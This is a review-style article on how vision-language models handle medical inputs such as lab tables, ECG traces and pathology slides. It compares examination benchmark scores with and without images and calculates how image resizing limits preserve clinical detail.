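# Extracting Information and Drawing Expert Inferences in Multimodal Medical AI: Pathology Images, Biosignals and Tabular Data

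## What extraction and expert inference mean, and how the models work

A vision-language model (VLM) is an AI model that takes images and text together and answers in text. Current versions of ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude are VLMs. Researchers have tried VLMs on X-rays, tissue slides, heart traces and laboratory reports, but their use in routine care is still at an early stage, according to Thirunavukarasu, Li and colleagues (2026) in *Clinical artificial intelligence applications of vision-language foundation models*. Many papers call VLMs "multimodal large language models", a term Thirunavukarasu and colleagues consider contradictory because a large language model by definition learns from text alone.

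Medical AI models have two different tasks, extraction and expert inference. Extraction means reporting what is explicitly present in an input, such as a number in a table cell or a label in a diagram. Expert inference means deciding what an input means for a patient, using trained perception and medical knowledge. A finding is an intermediate step between the two. It is a clinically named feature of the input that a clinician uses as evidence for a diagnosis. A complete reading identifies findings in the input, uses them to reach a diagnosis, and then uses the diagnosis to decide on care.

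### A number, a trace and a slide

Suppose a laboratory report lists potassium at 5.8 mmol/l, with a reference range of 3.5 to 5.3. Copying the 5.8 is extraction. Comparing it with the printed range is enough to find that potassium is raised, but diagnosing hyperkalaemia (too much potassium in the blood) requires a rule from outside the report. In *Treatment of Acute Hyperkalaemia in Adults*, a British guideline, Alfonzo, Harrison and colleagues (2026) set the threshold at 5.5, while acknowledging that there is no universal definition. They class 5.5 to 5.9 as mild, 6.0 to 6.4 as moderate and anything higher as severe. For an unexpected result outside hospital, they recommend a repeat test within three days if it is mild, a repeat within a day if it is moderate, and immediate admission if it is severe. They suggest hospital assessment even for a mild result if the patient is acutely unwell,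 but the potassium row doesn't show whether the patient is unwell.

Even comparing a result with the reference range can go wrong. Clotting blood releases potassium, so serum (the fluid left after clotting) gives higher values than plasma from an unclotted sample. Mei, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Establishment of Reference Intervals for Lithium Heparin Plasma Potassium in Adults*, measured both in 296 healthy adults and found a median difference of 0.23 mmol/l. Their hospital had been judging plasma samples against a serum range of 3.5 to 5.5 mmol/l. The new plasma range was 3.21 to 4.72 for men and 3.21 to 4.51 for women, and applying it reclassified 16.97% of 36,555 emergency results. Even if a model extracts a plasma value of 5.0 correctly, the result is normal on the old range and high on the new one. *The Paradox of Hyperkalaemia* describes an 89-year-old man whose potassium fell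 too low after doctors treated a high result by protocol. The case is a warning about pseudohyperkalaemia, in which potassium is high in the sample but not in the patient.

An electrocardiogram (ECG) records the heart's electrical activity through electrodes on the skin. Each normal beat begins with a small P wave from the upper chambers, followed by a sharp QRS complex from the lower chambers and a T wave as the lower chambers recover. The PR interval runs from the start of the P wave to the start of the QRS complex. Standard ECG paper moves at 25 mm per second, so each 1 mm square represents 40 milliseconds (ms), and a PR interval of 220 ms covers five and a half squares.

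Unless the machine has printed the PR interval, the reader has to find the P wave, mark two boundaries and measure between them. A result above 200 ms gives the finding "prolonged PR interval". In *2018 Guideline on the Evaluation and Management of Patients With Bradycardia*, Kusumoto, Schoenfeld and colleagues (2018) define the diagnosis as first-degree heart block if every P wave also leads to a QRS complex. They add that "delay" would be more accurate than "block", since no beat is blocked. The decision is often not to treat. Unless the patient has a progressive conduction disease, they generally consider a pacemaker for this kind of block only when the patient also has symptoms.

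The diagnosis also depends on conventions for paper speed and diagnostic threshold. *Cardiac conduction system abnormalities in ankylosing spondylitis* used recordings at 50 mm per second, where 220 ms fills eleven squares, and took 220 ms or more as its main criterion. A patient with an interval of 210 ms would have first-degree block under the American guideline but not under that criterion. A model that counts squares correctly but uses the wrong paper speed will get the interval wrong by a factor of two.

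Little can be extracted from a tissue slide without judgement. Even describing the glands in a prostate biopsy as irregular is a judgement, and irregular glands alone do not establish cancer. According to *Diagnostic utility of α-methylacyl CoA racemase (P504S) & HMWCK*, the diagnosis rests on the combination of gland arrangement, nuclear appearance and supporting features. *p40 as a Basal Cell Marker* lists enlarged nuclei, prominent nucleoli (dark spots inside the nuclei), glands that infiltrate between normal ones, and the absence of the basal cells that normally line a gland's outer edge. Atrophy and several benign overgrowths can look very similar to cancer. When a small group of glands shows some of the features but not all, pathologists report an "atypical small acinar proliferation", which means suspicious but not diagnostic. Extra stains can help, though *Artificial intelligence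 in prostate biopsy* (2026) warns that small or fragmented samples may remain ambiguous. Treatment, which ranges from active surveillance to removal of the prostate, depends on the diagnosis.

### Where reading ends and inference begins

In *Expertise in clinical pathology*, Jaarsma, Jarodzka and colleagues (2015) gave seven digital colon slides to 13 pathologists, 12 residents and 13 second-year medical students, and recorded their eye movements, navigation and explanations. Students described what they saw in words for appearance, such as "purple" and "round". Pathologists stated their findings as diagnoses, worked at lower magnification and moved around the slide less. *Eye tracking in Educational Science* summarises a related experiment in which participants saw each slide for two seconds. Novices gave the correct diagnosis 38% of the time, residents 87% and experts 85%. Two seconds leaves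 little time for step-by-step reasoning, so much of that gap probably comes from changes in perception through training. A pilot study of seven pathologists, *Eye Movements as an Index of Pathologist Visual Expertise*, found that the less experienced were more likely to look at, and return to, conspicuous regions with no diagnostic value.

Reading ECGs also takes training, and even trained readers often make mistakes. *Impact of automatic acquisition of key clinical information* cites a meta-analysis in which median accuracy was 42% for medical students and 74.9% for cardiologists.

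The boundary between extraction and expert inference therefore differs by input. Extracting a potassium value nearly gives the finding as well, whereas measuring an ECG interval already takes skill, and reading a slide requires inference from the first look.

Researchers also draw the boundary in different places, which makes their scores hard to compare. Liu, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *How Far Have Medical Vision-Language Models Come?*, sort questions into "understanding", which includes both visual recognition and recall of facts, and "reasoning". Their text reports lower scores for reasoning, but their tables, as captioned, mostly show the reverse, so little can be concluded from the comparison. Xu, Haresamudram and colleagues (2026), in *How Well Do Multimodal Models Reason on ECG Signals?*, separate identifying a finding from interpreting it, which is a clearer distinction. For the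 statement that irregular intervals between beats imply atrial fibrillation, a common rhythm disorder, they check "perception" by asking whether the intervals on this trace are irregular, and "deduction" by asking whether such irregularity indicates atrial fibrillation.

Their examples include failures of both extraction and inference. Claude Opus 4.5 correctly diagnosed a heart attack from one ECG trace, but justified the diagnosis with deep QS complexes that were not there. OpenTSLM, a smaller model built for signals, correctly reported inverted T waves on another trace, but missed the thickened heart muscle that the inverted waves and high voltage together indicated.

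*ECG-Reasoning-Benchmark* (Oh, Chung and colleagues, 2026) divides the chain further. Its software marks the waves in the raw signal, measures them, turns the measurements into findings and derives a diagnosis from combinations of findings. A model under test must then identify each finding, ground it and decide whether the diagnosis follows. Grounding means tying a stated finding to the place in the image or signal that shows it, here by choosing the right leads, time segment or range of values. Even dedicated software makes some errors when marking the waves. On a public test database, its precision was 1.000 for QRS complexes and 0.937 for P waves, which are needed to measure the PR interval.

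### The three parts of a vision-language model

Most VLMs consist of a vision encoder, a connector and a language model. The vision encoder turns an image into a sequence of vectors, which are lists of numbers that summarise the image's content. The connector, often called a projector or adapter, converts those vectors into visual tokens, which have the form that the language model uses for words. The language model then generates an answer one piece at a time from the visual tokens and the user's text.

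*CWCD* (2026), a paper on writing medical reports, gives the steps in symbols. For an image *I*, the encoder *E* produces features *I′* = *E*(*I*), and the connector λ produces visual tokens *v* = λ(*I′*). At each step, the language model takes as input the joined sequence (*v*, *u*, *r*), where *u* is the user's text and *r* is the part of the answer already written.

The parts are interchangeable to a degree. *MedGPT-oss* (2026) joins CLIP, a widely used general encoder, to an open language model through a connector with only two layers. ANTONI-α, the model in *Democratising Pathology Co-Pilots* (2025), keeps the language model from Google's MedGemma but replaces the encoder with one made for pathology.

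*Pretraining of Medical Visual Encoders Toward Multi-modal Large Language Models* (2026) emphasises that only the encoder receives the image directly. If the encoder produces almost the same vectors for a gland with basal cells and a gland without them, the language model cannot use the image to tell the two apart, however much medical knowledge it has. It will still produce an answer, and the wording of the question alone may be enough for it to answer correctly. Researchers check for this with an image-removal test, which compares the model's accuracy on the same questions with and without the image. The difference is called the image gain.

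### What goes into the model

A whole-slide image is a digital scan of an entire tissue slide, often several billion pixels. Pathologists zoom and pan through it as people do with an online map. A region image shows a small area of the slide, usually one that a person chose because it contains the relevant tissue. Choosing that area is part of the expert's work, so a good score on region images does not show that a model could have found the region itself.

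The standard 12-lead ECG records the heart's electrical activity from twelve angles. On the grid, time runs horizontally and voltage vertically, normally at 10 mm per millivolt. Xu and colleagues validated their method on ten-second recordings with 500 readings per second in each lead, or 60,000 numbers across the twelve leads. A model can receive these as numbers or as a plotted image. Claude Opus 4.5 did better at deduction with the plot, which Xu and colleagues attribute to the scarcity of raw signal arrays in general models' training data.

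Tables, too, can be given to a model as text or as pictures. Text bypasses the vision encoder, but with a picture the model must recognise the characters and match each value to its row and column before it can address a clinical question. In *Analysis of Blood Report Images Using General-Purpose Vision-Language Models*, Bakhsheshi and Beigy (2025) gave Qwen-VL-Max, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Llama 4 Maverick 100 pictures of blood reports, each with a question that a patient might ask. The three models' answers closely resembled one another, with an average similarity of 0.803 out of 1. The study did not score the answers against a correct reading, so this similarity does not show that they were accurate.

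### How studies count right and wrong answers

Suppose a model examines 100 ECGs, of which 20 show first-degree heart block.

| | Block present | Block absent | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model answers "block" | 12 | 8 | 20 |
| Model answers "no block" | 8 | 72 | 80 |
| Total | 20 | 80 | 100 |

Sensitivity is the share of true cases that the model detects, here 12 of 20, or 60%. Specificity is the share of unaffected cases that it correctly clears, here 72 of 80, or 90%. Plain accuracy is 84%, only 4 points above what a model would reach by always predicting "no block". Balanced accuracy, the mean of sensitivity and specificity, is 75% for this model and 50% for one that always predicts "no block".

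Cohen's kappa measures agreement beyond what chance would produce:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

In the table, the model's output matches the truth in 84% of cases. Each has 20% positives, so chance alone would produce agreement of 0.2 × 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.68. Kappa is (0.84 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68) = 0.5, where 0 means chance agreement and 1 means perfect agreement. Kappa can also compare two human readers when neither counts as the truth. Doctors often disagree on the readings used as the reference standard for models. In *Assessment of real-time electrocardiogram effects on interpretation quality by emergency physicians*, which covered 905 ECGs, emergency physicians and cardiologists agreed on major abnormalities in 66% of cases, with a kappa of 0.59.

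### What the evidence has to settle

Several 2026 studies suggest that the failure lies in perception. *RadSight* (2026) simplified radiology tasks step by step, from writing a report to naming a diagnosis to describing a lesion, and traced many high-level errors to weak perception of detail. In *Better Eyes, Better Thoughts* (2026), written-out reasoning lowered VLMs' scores on medical benchmarks, and image descriptions from an expert-level model largely reversed the drop. *Sage-Med* (2026) compared eight general models that reason before answering, including OpenAI's GPT-6.2-Sol, with 21 that do not. The reasoning group scored 9.62% higher on medical reasoning but slightly lower on broad image understanding, 65.92% against 67.68%. OpenTSLM's missed diagnosis shows that inference can also fail when perception is sound, and the balance between the two failures may differ across tables, biosignal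 traces and pathology slides.

Medical fine-tuning, the further training of a general model on medical images and text, may not remove the failure, because a specialist model can score higher by learning medical vocabulary without getting more information from the image. *Do Pathology Vision-Language Models Truly See Pathology?* (2026) found that pathology models did not consistently have a larger image gain than general ones, and that many models answered a substantial share of the questions without an image.

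The remaining question is whether answers are stable for the simplest inputs. The same patient's potassium row could reach a model as a sentence, a list of labelled fields or a photograph. The flip rate is the share of cases whose answer changes when someone rewrites the input without changing its facts. If a model recommends a repeat test for 5.8 mmol/l in one layout and emergency admission in another, its advice is not safe, even if it copies the number accurately. Measuring accuracy on a single layout cannot reveal such a change, so a test has to present each case in at least two layouts.

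## Examination scores by type of input, with and without the image

Much of the evidence on how VLMs handle medical images comes from examinations for doctors, which have official answers and sometimes the scores of human candidates. A typical question gives a short patient history, an image and five possible answers. A model can find the right answer by interpreting the image, but it can also do so by reasoning from the history, comparing the options or recalling the question from its training data, and the overall score does not distinguish between these.

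### How the image-removal test works

The image-removal test leaves the text of each question unchanged, so the image gain (accuracy with the image minus accuracy without it) measures what the image adds to the text. In *JMed48k*, Xun, Liu and colleagues (2026) ran this test with 20 models on 2,579 image questions from 11 Japanese licensing examinations. They recorded whether each model answered each question correctly both times, only with the image, only without it, or neither time. The image gain equals the share correct only with the image minus the share correct only without it, so it can be near zero even when removing the image changes the result on many questions. Hulu-Med 4B, a small medical model, had a gain of 0.3 points, yet removing the image made 8.3% of its answers wrong and corrected another 8.0%.

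Image gain also depends on how well a model guesses without the image. *PathoJev* (2026) reports two sizes of a pathology model that score almost the same on PathVQA, a set of pathology questions, with 94.6% for the smaller and 95.1% for the larger. Without images, the smaller model falls to 62.1% and the larger to 86.2%, for gains of 32.5 and 8.9 points. The larger model may use images just as well, but it answers more questions correctly from the text alone, which leaves less room for the image to raise its score.

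The result also depends on how researchers remove the image. In *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) found that GPT-5.1 scored lower when they told it the image was missing and asked for a guess than when they simply left the image out. Xun and colleagues counted refusals as wrong answers, which is sensible for an examination but raises the image gain of a model that rightly declines to answer without the image, as GPT-5 family models occasionally did.

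Some researchers replace the image with a blank one or with the image from another question. In one test in *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), extra training raised a model's accuracy from 50% to 57%. Shuffling the images among the questions lowered its accuracy by 25 points before this training but by only 13 afterwards, so the model had become less dependent on the right image.

### Scores on traces, tables and medical images

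Models' scores on the Polish specialist examination (PES) do not follow the order expected if they read labels and numbers well but misjudge traces and medical images. Licensed physicians and dentists take the PES after specialist training. In *Polish Medical Visual Question Answering*, Pokrywka, Grzybowski and colleagues (2026) gave nine models all 286 usable image questions from sessions between 2023 and 2026. Each question has five options, so guessing yields 20%. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 did best, scoring 79.0% when it reasoned before answering.

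The table shows accuracy with the full question and image. The intervals are Wilson 95% intervals, calculated here from the published scores.

| Input | Questions | GPT-5.6, reasoning | 95% interval | GPT-5.6, no reasoning | Qwen3.5-397B | Gemma 4 31B | GPT-5.4 nano, reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical images | 102 | 76.5% | 67–84% | 80.4% | 59.8% | 58.8% | 56.9% |
| Signal traces | 95 | 82.1% | 73–89% | 83.2% | 71.6% | 71.6% | 62.1% |
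| Plots | 23 | 78.3% | 58–90% | 69.6% | 69.6% | 69.6% | 60.9% |
| Diagrams | 32 | 71.9% | 55–84% | 62.5% | 62.5% | 34.4% | 37.5% |
| Tables | 20 | 85.0% | 64–95% | 75.0% | 60.0% | 70.0% | 55.0% |
| Mixed material | 14 | 85.7% | 60–96% | 78.6% | 57.1% | 35.7% | 14.3% |

In every column, scores are higher for signal traces, which include ECGs and recordings of brain activity, than for medical images or diagrams. The same holds for the two other configurations that Pokrywka and colleagues report by input type. Gemma scores 37 points higher on traces than on diagrams. These results count against the simple claim that models handle diagrams well and traces badly.

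The numbers are too small to establish a new order, though. GPT-5.6 with reasoning answered 17 of the 20 table questions correctly. For an observed share *p* among *n* questions, with *z* = 1.96, the Wilson interval is:

[*p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z* √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)] / (1 + *z*²/*n*)

With *p* = 0.85 and *n* = 20, the interval runs from 64% to 95%. The lower end is below the model's score on diagrams, and the upper end is above its score on anything else in the examination. For this one model, even the difference between traces (78 correct out of 95) and medical images (78 out of 102) could be due to chance. The agreement across models makes chance less likely, but they all answered the same questions, and the trace questions may have been easier.

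Pokrywka and colleagues matched human candidates' published answer sheets to 252 of the image questions and to 376 text-only questions from the same examination. The candidates answered 70.1% of the image questions and 69.8% of the text questions correctly, so the image questions were no harder for them. GPT-5.6 with reasoning scored 77.8% on image questions and 86.7% on text questions, so it led the candidates by less than 8 points on images and about 17 on text. Turning on reasoning added only 1.2 points to the model's score on image questions, compared with 7.7 on text questions.

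The human score is approximate. The examination body numbers the questions differently in two versions of each exam paper but publishes only one version, so the researchers had to use the answer key to match papers. They also averaged over individual answers, which gives more weight to papers with many candidates.

Scores on the Korean medical licensing examination are much higher. *KorMedMCQA-V* (Choi, Bae and colleagues, 2026) tested 51 models on 1,534 image questions from the 2012 to 2023 examinations. Google's Gemini 3 Pro scored 96.9%, compared with 22.4% for always choosing the most common option. GPT-5 scored 93.9%, 15 points more than the newer GPT-5.6 scored in Poland. Because scores differ this much between examinations, a score is hard to interpret without knowing which examination was used.

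| Input | Images | Gemini 3 Pro | GPT-5 | Mean of 51 models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ECG | 164 | 95.9% | 89.8% | 58.5% |
| Fetal heart-rate trace | 54 | 91.3% | 87.0% | 50.5% |
| X-ray | 586 | 97.0% | 93.6% | 55.2% |
| CT | 336 | 97.9% | 89.1% | 51.5% |
| MRI | 40 | 100% | 100% | 59.0% |
| Ultrasound | 138 | 97.2% | 97.2% | 54.5% |
| Endoscopy | 122 | 93.5% | 92.4% | 52.9% |
| Blood smear | 49 | 100% | 100% | 57.7% |
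| Photographs, diagrams and charts | 554 | 97.4% | 96.3% | 59.2% |

The 51 models scored among their highest on ECGs and their lowest on fetal heart-rate traces. Both are biosignals, so "signal" is evidently too broad a category to predict a score. Tissue slides have no separate row, so the near-perfect totals are almost no evidence of performance on pathology beyond blood smears.

Questions with several images were harder on average. The 51 models averaged 57.0% with one image, 53.8% with two and 50.3% with three or more. Gemini 3 Pro scored 97.7%, 96.0% and 87.2%, but the last figure represents five errors in 39 questions. The decline did not occur in every model, although Choi and colleagues describe it as consistent across all of them. In their table, GLM-4.6V, an open model, scored 80.0% with one image and 80.3% with three or more.

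The Korean study also tested medical models and the general models they were built from. Lingshu-32B scored 66.1%, compared with 63.0% for its general version, while the 7B versions tied at 46.6%. MedGemma 27B scored 56.8%, slightly below Gemma 3 27B at 57.3%. The original MedGemma 4B scored 34.4%, almost the same as its base model at 34.3%, but a revised version, MedGemma 1.5, reached 44.4%. The reasoning version of Qwen3-VL-8B beat the ordinary version by 20.4 points without any medical specialisation. Choi and colleagues did not repeat the examination without images, so these differences could come from better use of the text.

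### What models score without the image

Pokrywka and colleagues gave the models the answer options alone, the options with the question text, the options with the image, or all three. Nearly all models did worst with the options alone and best with all three. Adding the question text helped more than adding the image for every model except one of the weaker Polish ones.

Without the question text, the input doesn't include whether to pick the true statement or the false one, so even a model that read images perfectly would lose marks in that comparison. Questions that depend mainly on the image are a better test. The researchers judged that 140 questions met this description, that the image and text complemented each other in another 131, and that the text was enough in 15. The counts below are calculated from their published percentages for GPT-5.6.

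| Questions | Reasoning | Correct without image | Correct with image | Image gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image-dominant (140) | On | 76 (54.3%) | 103 (73.6%) | 19.3 points |
| Image-dominant (140) | Off | 60 (42.9%) | 101 (72.1%) | 29.3 points |
| All others (146) | On | 118 (80.8%) | 123 (84.2%) | 3.4 points |
| All others (146) | Off | 120 (82.2%) | 122 (83.6%) | 1.4 points |
| All (286) | On | 194 (67.8%) | 226 (79.0%) | 11.2 points |
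| All (286) | Off | 180 (62.9%) | 223 (78.0%) | 15.0 points |

GPT-5.6 clearly uses images, since adding them raised its score by 19 or 29 points while the text stayed the same. But with reasoning, it also answers more than half of the image-dominant questions correctly without an image, far above the 20% expected from guessing. Across all 286 questions, reasoning added 14 correct answers without images and only three with them. Because reasoning mostly improved its answers without images, its gain from seeing the image fell even though its accuracy rose. On the 146 other questions, the image made almost no difference to its score. Two other configurations scored slightly lower on those questions with the image than without it, Qwen3.5-397B by less than a point and GPT-5.4 nano with reasoning by 3.4 points.

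The Polish study does not report how much the images raised scores for each input type, so its high scores on traces may be partly due to informative question text. The larger Japanese study reports this gain for some types. For proprietary models, images raised scores by 9.2 points for X-rays and other scans, 7.6 for clinical photographs, 24.4 for charts, graphs and tables, and 38.1 for chemical structures. Xun and colleagues explain that a patient's history often suggests the diagnosis, whereas the text of a question about a chart or a molecule identifies what to look for but leaves out the values or the structure.

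The same pattern appears across professions. Images added 5.7 points on the physicians' examination, 31.6 on the pharmacists' and 39.8 on the public health nurses', although the last had only 36 image questions. Medical models gained less than 8 points from images in every profession, and their scores fell slightly on the physicians' examination. If the Korean licensing examination resembles the Japanese one for physicians, Gemini 3 Pro would keep most of its 96.9% without the images, but nobody has published a test of this.

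Outside licensing examinations, the gain from including the image varies even more. *The Illusion of Readiness in Health AI* (2025) found that GPT-5's score on image questions from the *New England Journal of Medicine* fell from 80.89% to 67.56% when the images were removed, while scores on similar questions from the journal *JAMA* stayed relatively stable. *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline* (2026) measured gains of 1.2 to 77.3 points across ten subject areas.

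Asadi and colleagues made the broadest claim about high scores without images. They tested Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro on six sets of questions, three of them medical. On average, the models' accuracy without images was 70–80% of their accuracy with them. This ratio ranged from 60% to 99% across individual question sets, with the medical sets towards the top.

This ratio overstates the problem because it includes lucky guesses. GPT-5.1 scored 65.5% on MedXpertQA-MM, a set of expert medical questions with five options. Pure guessing would score 20%, giving a ratio of 31%. Another medical set, VQA-RAD, consisted of yes-or-no questions, where guessing scores about 50%.

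Some of the counts in the paper also conflict with its claim that accuracy without images always exceeded the amount that images added. Gemini 3 Pro correctly answered 758 of 2,000 MedXpertQA-MM questions (37.9%) without images and 77.8% with them, so images added 39.9 points. GPT-5.1's results fit the claim better, since it scored 43.9% without images and gained 21.7 points with them.

As a remedy, Asadi and colleagues removed every question that at least one of three models had answered correctly without the image, which eliminated about three quarters of each of three question sets. On MicroVQA, a microscopy set, GPT-5.1's score with images then fell from 61.5% to 15.4%, and Gemini 3 Pro's from 68.8% to 23.2%. If three models guessed independently among five options, at least one would be right on 49% of the questions, so the filter discards many sound questions along with the flawed ones.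 It also keeps the questions that the models find hardest. GPT-5.1's 15.4% is below the rate for guessing, which suggests that the remaining questions contain misleading cues. Asadi and colleagues advise using the filtered scores only to compare the models that took part in the filtering.

### Clues in the text, clues in the options and memorised questions

In one of the Korean questions, a 67-year-old man has a sudden, severe headache, a stiff neck and vomiting, and candidates must diagnose him from a brain CT. These are classic symptoms of subarachnoid haemorrhage (bleeding around the brain), which is one of the five options, so a doctor could reasonably choose it from the history alone.

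A Polish question has a different weakness. It shows the head CT of an injured patient and asks which statement about the condition is false. Four of the options describe an epidural haematoma, a collection of blood between the skull and the brain's outer membrane. The fifth gives the usual cause of a subdural haematoma, which lies beneath that membrane. Anyone who knows both conditions can find the false statement without the scan.

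*MedQA-MM* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) estimated how much the question text and the image each add to scores, using 7,706 questions from six medical image sets. Thirteen configurations of open models averaged 29.7% with the options alone, 43.8% with the options and image, 54.0% with the options and question text, and 62.6% with all three. Adding the text to the options therefore raised scores by 24 points, and adding the image raised them by 14. Once the models had the text, the image added only 8.6 points, because the history already implied much of what the image showed.

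Wang and colleagues also rewrote the answer options to test whether models relied on particular clues in them. In 306 questions where the correct option was noticeably longer or more specific than the rest, they evened out the options while keeping the medical content the same, and accuracy fell by 6.58 points. It fell by 3.50 points when they removed words such as "always" and "never" that made wrong options implausible, and by 4.77 points when they removed telltale details of location or direction. After the length edits, the models chose the rewritten wrong options more often, as expected if they had been using length as a clue. Reviewers judged 142 of 150 sampled edits medically valid, but the edits, which GPT-5.4 proposed, may have made some questions harder in other ways.

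These effects are too small to explain most of what models score without images. Clues in the options can still help a model that is good at spotting them. On the text-only Polish questions, GPT-5.6 chose the right answer 42.9% of the time when given only the options. Pokrywka and colleagues suggest that some wrong options contain errors a knowledgeable reader can detect without the question. If so, the model is using medical knowledge, but not the knowledge the question was meant to test.

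Memorisation is harder to measure. Pokrywka and colleagues used a quiz in which another model rewords each question and the tested model must identify the original. They considered the estimated contamination negligible, but the ranges were wide, from 7.7% to 18.5% for GPT-5.4 nano on the image questions and from 15.4% to 29.0% for a Polish model. The quiz covered only the text, and they did not run it on GPT-5.6. The Korean questions come from released exam papers up to 14 years old, and Choi and colleagues report no contamination test. Comparing scores on questions published before and after a model's training would help show whether memorisation affects the results.

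Asadi and colleagues offer two pieces of evidence that models learn patterns in a question set. Without images, Gemini 3 Pro scored higher when the prompt named the set, which could reflect memory of the questions or just a better idea of what to expect. In the other experiment, they took a small language model that cannot process images and trained it on 100,000 chest X-ray questions from the ReXVQA set, with the images removed. On a private test from the same set, it beat all the leading VLMs and outscored radiologists by more than 10% on average. It could not have memorized the test, because its base version was about nine months older than the question set and the test questions were not public, so it must have learned patterns in how people or software had written the questions. A general model that takes the Polish examination has not been trained this way, so the experiment shows that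 a model can use such patterns to score well without images, but not that GPT-5.6 did so.

Of the three explanations, the question text has the strongest support. Adding it produces the largest change in score, and it accounts for the differences between input types in Japan. Clues in the answer options have a smaller but measurable effect. Memorisation remains a possible explanation for scores on the older public examinations. Removing the image cannot detect it, because a model can still give a memorised answer without the image, just as it can make a well-reasoned guess.

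Training may also encourage models to rely on text. *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline* argues that a VLM starts with a language model that is already good at predicting answers. If the VLM can answer most training questions correctly from the text, the remaining errors give its visual part little to learn from. Asadi and colleagues proposed a similar cause but did not test it.

### What a score can establish

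An examination score measures how often a model selects the official answer when given the history, image and options together. Human candidates use the same material and also rule out implausible options. But candidates for the Polish examination have already completed years of supervised clinical work, so the score is only part of the evidence that they can interpret images, while for a model it may be the only evidence.

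A large image gain is better evidence because it shows that information from the image changed the answers, though it doesn't show which information. Wang and colleagues found arrows, circles and other marks on thousands of images. When they erased such marks from 200 images, GPT-5.4 mini's accuracy fell by 3.55 points. They also found 65 questions where text printed in the image revealed or strongly suggested the answer. Reading such text is extraction, even if the question asks for a diagnosis.

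A correct answer can also come with false findings, as Claude Opus 4.5's ECG diagnosis did. *OpenMedReason* (2026) scored the answers and written reasoning of five models. When it replaced the images with blank ones, accuracy fell by roughly 25% and reasoning scores fell by 30–51%. The models sometimes still reached the right answer but could no longer justify it from the image. *Mirage Probes* (2026) compares answers with and without the image, because a single answer doesn't show whether the model used it.

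Another approach is to swap the image for one with the opposite finding and measure how often the answer changes, as *Vision-language models for chest radiography do not always need the image* (2026) does. The paper also shows why a score needs a baseline, since a text-only model scored 55.3% on its questions, but answering "no" every time would have scored 52.0%. Some tests, such as the ECG benchmark of Oh and colleagues, go further by checking each step from measurement to diagnosis.

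Examinations also never check whether a model notices that an image is missing. Asadi and colleagues sent models 200 questions about images without attaching any. Every model confidently described the nonexistent image more than 60% of the time on average, and a common instruction to rely on the visual evidence raised the rate to 90–100% for most models. In a separate test, they told Gemini 3 Pro that an image was attached when it was not, and asked for a diagnosis 200 times for each of five kinds of image. Its frequent answers included melanoma and a type of heart attack that needs immediate treatment. In a clinic, a failed upload could therefore produce an urgent diagnosis, even from a model that scored 97% on an examination.

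## How tables, slides and traces are turned into model input

A VLM can misjudge an image because resizing removed a detail, the vision encoder dropped it, or the language model received it but did not use it. Examination scores cannot distinguish these causes. However, developers publish their resizing rules, so we can calculate how much of the detail in a slide, trace or table remains after resizing.

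### From pixels to visual tokens

Most systems resize an image and then cut it into small squares called patches. The vision encoder turns each patch into a vector and adjusts each vector using the others, so that it also reflects the patch's surroundings. Many encoders then merge neighbouring vectors so that the language model has fewer visual tokens to process.

MedGemma 1.5, an open medical model from Google, works on images of 896 by 896 pixels and represents each with 256 visual tokens, according to the *MedGemma 1.5 Technical Report* (2026). It divides the image into 4,096 patches of 14 by 14 pixels, then merges each four-by-four block of patches into one token, which represents 56 by 56 pixels.

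Detail lost in resizing cannot be recovered, because many different originals shrink to the same small image. Turning a patch into a vector need not lose any detail. A colour patch 14 pixels wide consists of 588 numbers. In Gemma 3, the general model behind MedGemma, the encoder's vectors have 1,152 numbers, according to a comparison hosted by Hugging Face. Merging compresses the image more, since a single vector must then represent 9,408 pixel values. Neighbouring pixels are usually alike, so the merged vector can still represent them accurately, but what it keeps depends on the encoder's training.

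Other current models accept larger images. OpenAI uses patches 32 pixels wide, and GPT-6 Astra accepts up to 30,000 of them per image at its "original" setting but only 2,500 at "high". Claude models from version 4.7 onwards use patches 28 pixels wide. According to Anthropic's developer guide *Vision*, the system shrinks any image with a side longer than 2,576 pixels or that needs more than 4,784 patches. Google's *Media resolution* lists 280 to 2,240 tokens per image for Gemini 3 and 4, with a default of 1,120. The open Gemma 4 uses 70 to 1,120 tokens, according to Google's *Vision understanding*. One variant of Gemma 4, described in vLLM's *gemma4_unified*, has no separate vision encoder and converts raw patches directly into the language model's format.

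Some of the models in the examination studies had tighter limits on image size. For GPT-5 and GPT-5.1, OpenAI's system shrinks an image until its shorter side is at most 768 pixels, so these models' errors on fine detail may be weak evidence about newer models.

Radiology images can also lose shades of grey. Scanners often record 12 or 16 bits per pixel, or at least 4,096 shades, while the standard preparation software expects 8 bits, or 256 shades (Takeda and Sakai, 2026, *Does Medical Specialization of VLMs Enhance Discriminative Power?*). MedGemma 1.5 reduces this loss for CT by using the red, green and blue channels for three different density ranges. Slide scans are normally 8-bit colour images already, so their main problem is size.

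### Shrinking a slide and a trace

A slide scanned at 0.25 micrometres per pixel might measure 80,000 by 60,000 pixels, which covers 20 by 15 mm of glass. A nucleus 10 micrometres wide then spans 40 pixels. If the image is shrunk to 896 pixels wide, each pixel covers about 22 micrometres, and the nucleus is less than half a pixel wide. It still darkens that pixel slightly, so a region of densely packed nuclei can look darker. But the smaller image no longer shows the outline of the nucleus, any prominent nucleolus, or the basal cells that help a pathologist rule out prostate cancer.

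A ten-second ECG strip is 250 mm long at the standard paper speed. If the strip spans an image 896 pixels wide, each millimetre takes up 3.6 pixels. A normal PR interval of 180 ms is then 16.1 pixels long and a prolonged one of 220 ms is 19.7, a difference of 3.6 pixels, or about a quarter of a patch's width.

The table repeats both calculations with current limits, assuming that the slide fills the image and the ECG strip is scanned separately at 300 dots per inch.

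| Model and setting | Width of slide image | 10-micrometre nucleus | 40 ms on ECG strip | Patch width |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MedGemma 1.5 | 896 px | 0.45 px | 3.6 px | 14 px |
| Claude 4.7 and later | 2,212 px | 1.1 px | 10.3 px | 28 px |
| GPT-6 Astra, high | about 1,830 px | 0.9 px | 11.8 px | 32 px |
| GPT-6 Astra, original | 6,400 px | 3.2 px | 11.8 px | 32 px |

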